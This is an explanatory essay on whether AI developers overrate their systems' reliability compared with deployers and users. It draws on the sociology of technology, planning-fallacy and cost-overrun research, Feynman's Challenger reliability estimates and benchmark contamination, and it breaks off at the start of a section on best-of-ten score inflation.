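# Do AI developers systematically overrate their systems compared with deployers and users?

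## What would it mean for developers to overrate their systems?

Overrating an AI system means expecting it to work better than it does. The person who decides when a system is ready for use usually works for the company that built it. The company's staff have watched the system fail in ways outsiders haven't, so they ought to know its weaknesses best. But they also stand to gain the most from its release, and they have spent months or years wanting it to work. Whether their knowledge or their desire for it to work affects their judgment more is an empirical question, and posing it properly takes some care.

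A *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI system, including everyone who works there, such as researchers, testers, managers and sales staff. A *deployer* is an organisation that puts the system to work. A *user* is a person who works with the system or relies on its output. When a software firm sells a hospital a program that drafts discharge letters, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The doctor who checks and signs the letters is a user, and so is the patient who takes the tablets listed in them. These roles can overlap. A hospital that retrains the program on its own records is also partly a developer, and programmers at an AI company may use their own model all day.

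People at the same company can have different opinions of its product. Suppose a tester who has spent a month trying to break the letter-drafting program expects 94% of its letters to be right. A researcher expects 96%, the product manager expects 98%, and the company advertises 99% in its brochure. No single figure is "what the developer believes", and the 99% may not be anybody's honest estimate. The climate modeller Isaac Held described a similar spread in his own field, in a comment on *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modellers. He wrote that some of his colleagues oversold their research, while others were exceptionally modest or even too hard on it. Any finding about "developers" therefore depends on whose estimates the study collected. The same is true of deployers, because the manager who signed the contract has a decision to defend and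 the night nurse doesn't.

### The terms

*Reliability* is how often a system does what it should under the conditions in which people use it. Those conditions cause most of the difficulty. A program can get 99% of its test letters right and do worse on a ward where half the notes are missing. Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, quotes an old challenge from David Benson, a computer scientist at Washington State University. Benson asked readers of several electronic bulletin boards to name one real-time computer system that had worked adequately the first time people other than its developers used it for something other than testing. They offered only one candidate, and people disputed it. The challenge wasn't a survey, and software practice has changed since, but the first real use by outsiders is the right moment to examine.

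*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out true. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance is well calibrated if about ninety of them happen. In machine learning, the word usually describes a model's confidence in its own answers. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of how people revise their moral verdicts, distinguishes this sense from the certainty that groups of people express. The distinction matters for AI developers too, because people selling a model that is well calibrated about its answers may still be badly calibrated about the model itself.

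*Overconfidence* is confidence higher than the record of outcomes supports. It includes giving ranges that are too narrow. If an engineer puts a system's performance "somewhere between 98.5% and 99.5%" and it turns out to be 96%, the middle of the range was too high and the range left too little room for error.

A developer's estimate may be too high because of *optimism bias*, a sincere tendency to expect better outcomes than occur, or *strategic misrepresentation*, a deliberately favourable estimate given to win approval, money or customers. The two look alike from outside, as one of MacKenzie's cases illustrates. In the 1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed a microchip called VIPER and set out to prove mathematically that its detailed design matched its specification. The press declared the chip free of design faults. A businessman put much of his limited capital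 into licensing the technology but sold far fewer chips than he had expected, while computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, disputed the claim of proof. He sued, but his company ran out of money before the case reached a hearing, so no court examined whether the chip's designers believed the claims made for it or whether someone had knowingly let customers believe too much.

Developers have an incentive to nudge their estimates upward because expressed confidence persuades people, but that incentive may be weaker than sellers suppose. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* summarises work by van der Bles and colleagues, who found that people's trust drops only a little when they learn that a figure or factual claim is uncertain. They also found that verbal hedges account for most of the drop, while numerical ranges reduce trust less. A developer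 who wrote "94% to 97%" in a brochure might therefore lose fewer customers than its sales department expects.

### A gap between two groups

Suppose that before a system's release, its developer predicts it will succeed on 99% of tasks and a deployer predicts 95%. In ordinary use, it then succeeds on 960 of 1,000 tasks.

The outcome was 96%, so the developer was 3 percentage points too high and the deployer 1 point too low. The developer's figure implied 10 failures in every thousand letters, and there were 40, so the actual failure rate was four times what the developer's figure implied. The deployer expected 50 failures and overstated the rate by a quarter. When success rates are near 100%, it is nearly always better to count failures, because somebody has to catch and repair them, and a hospital that hires enough staff to deal with 10 bad letters in every thousand will not cope well with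 40.

Now forget the outcome and keep only the two estimates. They differ by 4 points, and they would differ by 4 points however the system had performed:

| Successes in 1,000 tasks | Developer (said 99%) | Deployer (said 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | exactly right | 4 points too low |
| 970 | 2 points too high | 2 points too low |
| 960 | 3 points too high | 1 point too low |
| 950 | 4 points too high | exactly right |
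| 920 | 7 points too high | 3 points too high |

In the top row, the developer judges the product accurately and the deployer is too cautious. In the bottom row, both overrate it. The gap between their views isn't enough to tell these rows apart. In the bottom row, a researcher who treated the deployer's view as the truth would put the developer's error at 4 points instead of 7. This mistake is easy to make because the more cautious group tends to sound wiser.

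Chance also affects the result. If the tasks are independent, a system with a true success rate of 95% will succeed on 960 or more out of 1,000 in roughly one run in twelve, so the deployer's estimate might have been exactly right. Chance is very unlikely to explain the developer's error, because a system that truly succeeds 99% of the time would almost never fail 40 times in 1,000. A small trial would not support that conclusion. Two failures in 50 tasks is also a 96% success rate, but a system with a true rate of 99% will fail at least twice in about 9% of trials of that size. Many disputes about whether a system performs as its makers promised rest on trials not much bigger than that.

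### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct way to show that someone overrates a system is to record their forecasts of how it will perform and compare them with what happens. Over many forecasts, this can establish overconfidence. It can't show that developers are more overconfident than deployers or users unless those groups also made forecasts about the same systems, and it doesn't distinguish sincere optimism from sales talk. Safety adds a complication, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If engineers expect a system to fail often and therefore add a backup, it may rarely fail, and their forecast will look too pessimistic.

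Much more of the evidence compares a builder's claim with the result of an *independent test*, one designed and run by people who neither built the system nor depend on its builder. This can show that a published figure doesn't hold up under other conditions, which is often all that a buyer needs to know. It is much weaker evidence about anyone's state of mind, because the testers may have used harder tasks, an older version, or a different definition of success. A figure can also be too high without anyone being biased. Suppose a firm builds ten equally good versions of a program, tests each on a modest sample, and releases the one with the best score. That score was partly luck, and it will probably fall when someone tests the version again. The firm overrates its product, in the sense that matters to customers, when it quotes that score.

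Another approach is to compare one group's beliefs with another's. Such comparisons are easy to make, and most surveys of AI practitioners and the public are of this kind. They can show that the groups disagree but not which group is right, for the reason given in the table above. Sometimes they can't even establish disagreement, because a developer asked "how reliable is it?" may think of the system's results on a test set, while a nurse may think of how it performed on a recent shift.

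### Do builders see the faults first or last?

Sociologists were debating builders' confidence in their technology long before current AI systems existed. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance, MacKenzie (1990) proposed a "certainty trough", in which the uncertainty people see in a technology falls and then rises with their distance from where knowledge about it is produced. Those who produce the knowledge see a good deal of uncertainty because they remember the judgment calls that went into it. Those who are committed to the technology but only use the knowledge see the least. Outsiders, who distrust the institutions behind the technology or prefer a competing one, see the most.

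In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) cited several pieces of research suggesting that the relationship between closeness to a technology and trust in it is more complicated than a straight line. He called the intuitive view, that the people nearest a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it, an oversimplification.

Some of the material in *Knowing Machines* fits it. In interviews with MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi, nuclear weapons designers stressed how much their knowledge of the weapons rested on human judgment, and how little on hard fact or sure deduction from theory, even though the technical side of their field was well established, almost routine. MacKenzie concedes that the designers may have had specific reasons for saying so. One plausible reason for stressing doubt is strategic, since a country whose weapons depend on the designers' judgment has reason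 to keep paying them.

MacKenzie's essay on deaths involving computers points the same way. Computers seemed to him inherently dangerous and full of undetected errors, yet they had killed fewer people than one would expect. His explanation was that system designers generally believed computers to be dangerous, so they added mechanical interlocks, backup systems and other devices to limit the damage. He saw a risk of too much trust among operators, such as pilots who, after hundreds or thousands of hours of flawless automated flight, may begin to trust the equipment and stop checking the other information in front of them. This pattern of wary designers and trusting users fits the trough, although MacKenzie put little weight on his own numbers and did not measure anyone's beliefs.

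In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen took the trough to imply that producers are the best judges of their own product's accuracy, and she disputed this. She had observed and interviewed people who build general circulation models, the large computer simulations used to project climate change, and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings.

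In passages that Climate Audit reprinted, meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado complained of a "fortress mentality" among the developers. These meteorologists used the models or wanted to, and would have liked a chance to check them. One told Lahsen that the developers had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter". Modellers in one group joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite whenever its data failed to support their model. Lahsen thought such jokes might show that the modellers recognised their own tendency to favour the model. A reader of the blog replied, fairly, that people who joke about tampering with data are acknowledging uncertainty rather than denying it.

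Lahsen's study shows that builders can have blind spots that nearby users lack, so builders don't always know best. It doesn't show how common this is. Lahsen herself says only "sometimes", and the complaints came from people who felt shut out and had some reason to be annoyed. Held, in the same comment, said that most modellers spend the bulk of their time comparing their models with observations and studying the differences.

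The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because MacKenzie's curve concerns how much uncertainty people see overall, while Lahsen's finding concerns whether they can identify particular faults. A developer might correctly estimate a success rate of about 96% without knowing which 4% of tasks will go wrong, while a nurse might know exactly which kind of letter the program gets wrong but badly misjudge the overall rate. Being more doubtful also doesn't necessarily make someone more accurate. A tester who expects 90% from the system in the example is more doubtful than everyone else but is off by 6 points, twice the developer's error.

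Their main disagreement is about how closeness to a system affects the people who build it. In MacKenzie's account, builders learn where the guesswork is, while in Lahsen's they become attached to the system and stop listening to people who haven't built anything. There is some reason to think that building teaches less with modern AI than it used to. The designer of a gyroscope knows which figures were measured and which were estimated, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes that behaviour down as a design. Google PAIR, which publishes guidance for designers of AI products, warns that even a system's developers may not know precisely how it works. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, goes further and states that a model's limitations are generally clear to neither its developer nor its users. If so, insiders' advantage over outsiders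 is mostly a longer record of tests, which is still very useful provided that the tests resemble the way the system is used.

The point about companies and beliefs also makes the trough hard to apply to AI companies. A developer's testers and researchers are close to the technology, but its sales director is committed to the product and relies on figures that other people produce. On MacKenzie's curve, the sales director belongs at the bottom of the dip, next to the enthusiastic customer. So if MacKenzie is right, one developer will contain some of the most doubtful informed people and some of the least doubtful, and the confidence of its public statements will depend on who writes them. Lahsen found something similar with climate models, which people build at several sites and whose producers and users are hard to tell apart. She wanted a picture with more dimensions than distance.

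### The missing study

In principle, a researcher could test this by picking one AI system and, before its release, agreeing with everyone involved on what counts as a success. Engineers, testers, managers and sales staff at the developer, managers at the deployer, and the eventual users would each privately estimate how often the system would succeed, and give a range. The researcher would also record the success rate the developer advertises, because a gap between that and what its staff privately expect is about the best available sign of strategic misrepresentation. People with no stake in the result would then count successes in real use and compare each estimate with the actual rate.

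Nobody seems to have done this for an AI system. If someone has, the result is hard to find.

The choice of scoring rule affects how large the gap between developers and deployers appears. A common choice is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the developer in the example gives every task a 99% chance of success, the score is 0.96 × 0.01² + 0.04 × 0.99², or 0.0393. The deployer, at 95%, gets 0.0385. The scores are almost the same, even though the developer underestimated the failure rate by a factor of four. The logarithmic score, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes forecasts that were nearly certain and wrong much more heavily. It gives the developer 0.194 and the deployer 0.169. For systems that mostly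 work, where the disagreement is about rare failures, a researcher who reported only the Brier score could conclude in good faith that the two groups differed little.

Legal risk, rather than the arithmetic, has probably discouraged developers from measuring overrating. A developer would have to let outsiders collect its employees' candid doubts in writing before release, with names or at least job titles attached. If the system later hurt someone, a claimant's lawyer would soon ask for those records.

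## How well do engineers predict the cost, timing and failure of what they build?

Engineers have long recorded forecasts of their own work, but mostly of how long it will take and what it will cost. Few have recorded forecasts of how often the finished product will fail. The cost and time forecasts are still worth examining because completion dates and final costs are hard to dispute.

### The planning fallacy

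In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the *planning fallacy*, in which people confidently believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. People keep making this mistake about tasks they have done many times, so inexperience alone doesn't explain it.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. About 30% of the students met their own best estimate. Slightly more than half missed even the date they had given on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

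Students who expected to take longer than their classmates still generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor could therefore have used the predictions to judge which thesis would arrive first, but should have added three weeks to estimate when it would arrive.

Buehler and colleagues also tested whether the students were only telling the interviewer what they hoped. They asked another group of 104 students about tasks they meant to finish within the week, and warned some of them that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. The warning made no difference. On average the students said they were 74% certain of finishing their schoolwork by the time they had predicted, and 37% of them did.

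Another group thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of what they said concerned their plans for the task, 7% their past experience and 3% anything that might go wrong. The researchers then tried to make students use their experience. They set a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Some students predicted unprompted. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, and some of these also had to write a plausible story in which they finished this assignment at their usual time. A separate group of observers predicted when the unprompted students would finish. The observers knew the deadline and the student's prediction, and had read the student's thoughts about the task, past completion times, or both.

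| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error, early or late (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, unprompted | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who also linked the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Merely remembering the past didn't help. Linking it to the present task removed the optimism, but the errors were as large as before, now split about equally between overestimates and underestimates.

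The observers' predictions are the most relevant in the table for comparing developers with outsiders. The observers thought about obstacles and past performance far more than the students did and were much more cautious, but they were no more accurate. Their average error was somewhat larger than the students', although the difference could be due to chance. They predicted finish times that were too late because the students finished this assignment earlier than they usually finished similar work. If the assignment had been unusually hard, observers who relied on the students' history would probably have been too optimistic.

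An hour of computer work differs from an engineering project, but *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, reports the same tendency across personal, academic and work tasks. Buehler and colleagues also mention a 1970 study by Kidd in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul power station equipment.

### Transport and IT projects

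Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor who studies how organisations plan and manage big projects, has the largest collection of data on them. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar et al., 2018) reports that 86% of large transport projects cost more than the budget used in the decision to build them. The average overrun was 28% after inflation. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives earlier averages of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

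The same paper also compares forecast and actual use, which is closer to reliability than cost is because it concerns what the finished project would do. New railways carried, on average, 51% fewer passengers than planners had forecast, while new roads carried 9.5% more traffic than forecast. A universal habit of overrating doesn't explain both results, since it should have put road traffic below the forecast too. Rail planners may have had more to prove, or road planners may have failed to foresee how many people would drive.

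Information technology is closer to AI and shows a different pattern. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected 5,392 IT projects from companies and US government agencies, 4,677 of which had both estimated and actual costs. The median project finished on budget, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, which surprised the researchers because smaller studies had found more overruns.

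A few enormous overruns account for the gap between the median and the average. The worst in proportion was a job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns follow a power law, and the chance that such a project costs at least *x* times its estimate is roughly (*x*/2)^−1.3. So about 41% of the projects that at least double in cost reach at least four times their estimate, and about 12% reach at least ten times. The researchers found more projects at the extreme than this formula predicts. Overruns of that size would almost never happen under the bell-shaped distribution that managers often assume.

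The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share their records, and firms that keep good records may also run projects well. The data also leave out projects cancelled partway through.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) found much the same pattern in 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project came in on budget and took 24% longer than planned, but 18% went over budget by more than a quarter, and the typical overrun in that group was 130%. Projects whose own staff described them as unique were three times as likely to be in that group. Unusual projects may be riskier, but people who think their project is unique also have an excuse to ignore how other projects turned out.

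Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that a normal-looking IT project can end up costing ten times its budget because the parts of the system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. They simulated a system of 300 components, about half with no connections, most of the others with a few, and two with very many. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran and passed the problem on to every component connected to it. The total costs had a tail much like the one in the real data. Chain reactions are therefore a possible explanation, though the researchers chose the number of connections and took the largest possible overrun from their real data. Because the simulation didn't assume any optimism, it also suggests that extreme overruns can happen without bias. A team could estimate each component honestly and fairly well, and still have no idea what the whole system would cost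 if one well-connected component went wrong.

### Bias or changes of scope?

Flyvbjerg blames most overruns in transport on the people who make the estimates. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) called the research "fake news" and attributed overruns mainly to changes in scope and the complexity of large projects. On this view, a railway built with two more stations than planned hasn't really exceeded its estimate, because the estimate didn't include those stations.

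They also objected to the starting point for measuring overruns. A budget drawn up when a government decides to build is rougher than one drawn up when it signs contracts, so measuring from the earlier budget produces larger overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors, but that the decision to build was based on the earlier one. For a release decision, they are surely right to use the earlier estimate. If a hospital buys software because it was advertised as 99% accurate, a better estimate is of little use after the hospital has signed the contract.

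They replied that changes of scope are real but aren't the root cause. Planners know from past projects that clients add things, diggers find archaeological remains and the weather turns bad, but they still don't allow enough for these problems.

Much of this disagreement is about what an estimate should cover. If it covers only one particular design, the estimator isn't to blame when the design changes. But a minister needs to know how much money the project will eventually take, and that estimate should include the changes that usually happen. Flyvbjerg's position has a weakness too. If every unforeseen change counts as something the planner should have foreseen, then any overrun becomes evidence of bias and the theory can't be disproved.

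Flyvbjerg and colleagues offer a test for honest mistakes, which they argue should produce overestimates of cost about as often as underestimates. In transport projects, underestimates are far more common, and random error would produce such a lopsided result less than one time in a thousand.

This rules out random error in the projects that got built, but it doesn't show that the estimators were biased. Suppose five cities each plan a tram line that will really cost 100 million. Their engineers make honest estimates of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 million, which are right on average. The government funds the two with the lowest estimates. Both overrun, one by 25% and the other by 11%, and a researcher who looks only at finished tram lines concludes that planners always underestimate costs. The same selection effect makes the best-scoring of ten equally good programs look better than it is. Costs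 are also skewed, since a project can cost five times its estimate but can't cost less than zero.

Overruns and underruns were about equally frequent among the IT projects in the 2022 data, so the errors look honest by the standard that Flyvbjerg and colleagues set in 2018. IT estimators seem to misjudge the small chance of a catastrophe.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui went too far when they wrote that no evidence supports the claim of deception, because some planners have admitted it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote interviews in which forecasters told the planning scholar Martin Wachs that they had to keep revising their figures until their superiors were satisfied. One planner repeatedly raised the expected number of passengers and lowered the expected cost to please a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the line did worse than promised, the politician told the press that the staff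 had made a big mistake. Such confessions prove that strategic misrepresentation happens, but not how often, because interviewers hear only from people willing to talk.

Wachs's politician also shows why it is hard to tell a lie from a sincere hope. Someone with only the published forecast and the final accounts could see that the number was too low, but not whether the planner or the politician had believed it, or whether the politician had deliberately avoided asking. Flyvbjerg expects misrepresentation to explain more, and optimism less, as political pressure rises, and he thinks most large organisations contain both. That is plausible, but it doesn't help much with any single forecast.

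Financial incentives seem to affect honest optimists as well as liars, so they may not help tell the two apart. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that, in existing experiments, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the fallacy, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. The paper proposes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. If so, sincere beliefs can still shift towards what is pleasant or profitable to believe, and a company that pays a bonus for an early release may get overoptimistic forecasts without asking anyone to lie.

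### Forecasting from similar projects

The best-known remedy is *reference class forecasting*, which means estimating an outcome from the record of similar finished projects before considering the details of the present one. Kahneman liked to illustrate the need for it with his own failure, which Flyvbjerg retells. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and the members' private estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's expert on curriculum development, who had just given an estimate in that range, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

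The forecaster using this method first chooses finished projects that resemble the new one. The group must be large enough for meaningful statistics but similar enough for a fair comparison. The forecaster then calculates how far each project's final cost departed from its estimate and ranks the results from the largest saving to the largest overrun. The last step is to decide how much risk of overrun is acceptable and read off the matching figure.

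Suppose a new project is estimated to cost 10 million, and 80% of similar projects cost no more than 50% above their estimates. A forecaster can then calculate, without knowing what will go wrong, that a budget of 15 million leaves a 20% chance of an overrun, provided that the new project is like the old ones.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Flyvbjerg, who worked out the percentages for it with the consultancy Cowi, gives the amounts that planners had to add to their cost estimates:

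| Type of project | Finished projects in the class | Added for a 50% chance of overrun | Added for a 20% chance of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Railways | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The first recorded use was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, making about £320 million. Ove Arup, the engineering firm reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament's tram committee, applied the railway figures instead. It calculated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

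The Edinburgh tram went on to cost more than that, and Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited it as a failure of the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that a forecast with a 20% chance of overrun should fail one time in five, and that the planners had gone back to conventional estimates anyway. The first point is correct, and it also means that a single success would have proved very little. Judging the method requires checking whether about a fifth of a large batch of such forecasts fail.

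The published evidence for reference class forecasting is encouraging, though most of the summary comes from the method's advocates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues count a dozen independent evaluations in its favour. In one of them, Batselier and Vanhoucke used data from real construction projects and found that the method predicted both cost and duration better than the alternatives. Most management techniques have weaker support. The student experiments suggest a limit, however. Linking a prediction to past experience removed the students' optimism but did not make their individual errors any smaller. Getting the total budget about right is useful to a ministry with 200 projects, but it is less useful to a manager who wants to know whether one particular project is in trouble.

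For IT the limits are more serious, because the distribution of overruns has a fat tail. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's sample, 18% of projects overran by more than 25%. A manager with a $10 million estimate could therefore budget $12.5 million and think it prudent to accept an 18% chance of exceeding that. But the typical project in that 18% overran by 130%, so a project that exceeded the budget would cost about $23 million, and possibly much more. Quoting one percentile hides the size of that overrun. The comparison also requires similar projects, which Flyvbjerg concedes are hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. A better technique won't help when someone has lowballed an estimate on purpose and doesn't want to correct it, so for those cases he recommends independent review and penalties.

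### How sure is "90% sure"?

Overconfidence includes ranges that are too narrow as well as estimates that are too low. Researchers who study software estimation have measured these narrow ranges directly.

In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen reviewed earlier surveys and found that software projects overran their estimated working time by 30% to 40% on average, with no improvement in 10 to 20 years. When project leaders were "90% sure" that the working time would fall within a given range, it did so only 60% to 70% of the time. Some of this error comes from the difficulty of predicting software work. A simple formula based on floor area and height predicted the cost of buildings in Hong Kong with a maximum error below 7%, while a similar formula for software, based on a standard measure of program size, had an *average* error of 44%.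 But that difficulty doesn't excuse the narrow ranges, because people who know that something is hard to predict can always give a wider range.

One would expect practice to help, particularly with quick and clear feedback. Gruschke and Jørgensen set up nearly ideal conditions for it. They hired five student developers, all strong Java programmers, to write a series of small programs over five days. Before each one, the student estimated how long it would take, and then gave the chance that the actual time would fall within three ranges around that estimate. After finishing, the student compared the estimate with the actual time and began the next task. The average results for the first and last five tasks were:

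| Range around the estimate | First five: confidence | First five: actually inside | Last five: confidence | Last five: actually inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 110% | 50% | 16% | 43% | 8% |
| 60% to 150% | 82% | 68% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% to 200% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 88% |

After days of being told how wrong their estimates were, the students as a group were as overconfident as when they began, believing their estimates were much more precise than they were. They weren't optimistic, though. Most students' estimates were too high about as often as too low, and one student consistently expected tasks to take longer than they did.

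The averages hide some differences between individuals. Three of the five improved for at least one of the ranges, and those three used an explicit method, such as checking how often earlier results had fallen inside the range. The two who showed little sign of learning relied mainly on feel. With only five people, this only hints that an explicit method helps. Interviews also showed that some students counted an estimate as a success when the actual time fell just outside the range, and people who score themselves that generously can't learn much from feedback.

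Gruschke and Jørgensen repeated the exercise with ten professional developers, who each completed the same five tasks on a working web system. Across both groups, most developers started out overconfident and stayed so. The researchers also cite earlier work that found higher overconfidence on teams where at least one member claimed to know a great deal about the task. Knowing their systems best may therefore not make developers good judges of them. Knowledge should reduce a person's errors, but it also seems to make people feel justified in giving narrower ranges. If the ranges shrink faster than the errors, the expert ends up worse calibrated than a novice.

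### Predicting failure

None of this is direct evidence about reliability. Forecasts of cost and time are mostly about how a group of people will work, what their client will ask for and what suppliers will charge, while a forecast of reliability is about the thing they have made. Reliability ought to be easier to predict, because developers can test a program on a thousand letters before they release it, but nobody can try out next year's schedule in advance. But misjudgments of reliability can last longer, because a developer may never hear about a wrong dose in a discharge letter, whereas everyone notices when a project is late.

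A large error of one kind can even accompany a small error of the other. A team may overrun its schedule by three months because it spent them finding faults, and end up with a safer product and a realistic opinion of it. Another team may finish on time because it skipped the tests. The results on cost and time make it more plausible that developers overrate their systems, since the same people make both kinds of forecast under similar pressures, but they don't show by how much or whether any particular system is overrated.

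Engineers predict physical failure more accurately than cost or timing. In a well-known exercise that Hynes and Vanmarcke described in 1976, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment on soft clay could go before the ground beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. But when workers raised the embankment until it failed, the height was outside all seven ranges.

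If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been one in 128. Their errors can't have been fully independent, because they were predicting the same event from much the same information, and one unexpected property of the clay could have thrown off every prediction. The seven misses should therefore be treated as one observation. Still, these were leading experts working within their specialty, and they were predicting the failure of somebody else's embankment, so the result is hard to attribute to salesmanship or attachment to their own work. Independent testers may be as prone to this kind of overconfidence as developers are.

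After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk, and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

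The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. That is about one loss in 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two accidents are enough to reject the managers' figure, but too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Anything from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 500 would be reasonably consistent with them.

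The engineers deserve a little less credit than they usually get. Feynman collected their opinions after the accident, and an estimate of 1 in 100 was easier to give once one of the first 25 flights had ended in disaster. The 110 later flights, on a vehicle that NASA had partly redesigned, are a fairer test. One of them was lost, which is close to the engineers' figure, though the number could easily have been none or two. Feynman also asked only a small number of people. In a later memoir, he describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers' answers were about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that it couldn't be quantified and, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000.

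Feynman's figures for the main engines also complicate the story of honest engineers and deluded managers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the engines on the customer's side, said 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. Among the engineers, the builder's were the most confident and the outsider was the least, as one would expect if developers overrate their systems. But the customer's managers were more confident still. They were further from the engine than anyone at Rocketdyne and had a launch schedule to keep, which puts them near the bottom of MacKenzie's certainty trough, with the committed users.

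NASA had a reference class for the Shuttle's boosters. A range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the same type as the boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, whereas the Shuttle did, so its chance of success had to be very close to 1. This is a clear example of people claiming that their project is unique, and the officials were treating the Shuttle's need to be reliable as evidence that it was reliable.

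The split between engineers and managers implies that findings about developers depend on whose estimate reaches the decision-maker. On the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the company sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The developer's official opinion of its product that night was therefore the managers' opinion.

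## How much worse do systems score when someone else tests them?

Systems usually score lower when outsiders test them than when their builders do. This happens even though test scores seem to leave less room for opinion than the effects of cold on rubber, which Thiokol's engineers and managers could disagree about. If a program answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, everyone at the company should count the same 350. The gap is large in violence prediction and the analysis of genetic data, the fields where researchers have compared builders' tests with independent ones most carefully. Chatbots haven't been compared as carefully. The gap can arise even when builders are honest.

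### How an honest test comes out too high

The simplest cause is that developers test their systems on familiar data. A developer who has worked with the same discharge letters for a year has fixed the program's mistakes on those letters, and the program may do worse on letters from another hospital. Developers also train language models on so much text that it may include the test questions and their answers, a problem engineers call *contamination*.

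*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did sharply worse on LeetCode programming exercises that appeared after the models' release or the end of their training data than on older ones. That suggests the models had partly memorised the older exercises, although the newer ones may also have been harder. The overview also warns that scores on recent questions can be noisy. Searching the training data for copies of the test can't rule out memorisation, because it can miss reworded questions.

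Developers also put more work into their own system than into its rivals. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, describe how this happens in research on software for biology. Researchers look for a bug when their new method does badly on a dataset, but accept the result when a competing method does badly. Each bug they fix may be real, so no single step is dishonest, but they end up comparing a program they have carefully debugged with one they haven't checked.

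### The best of ten

When a developer reports only its best score, as with the firm that had ten equally good versions of a program, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much luck raises that score.

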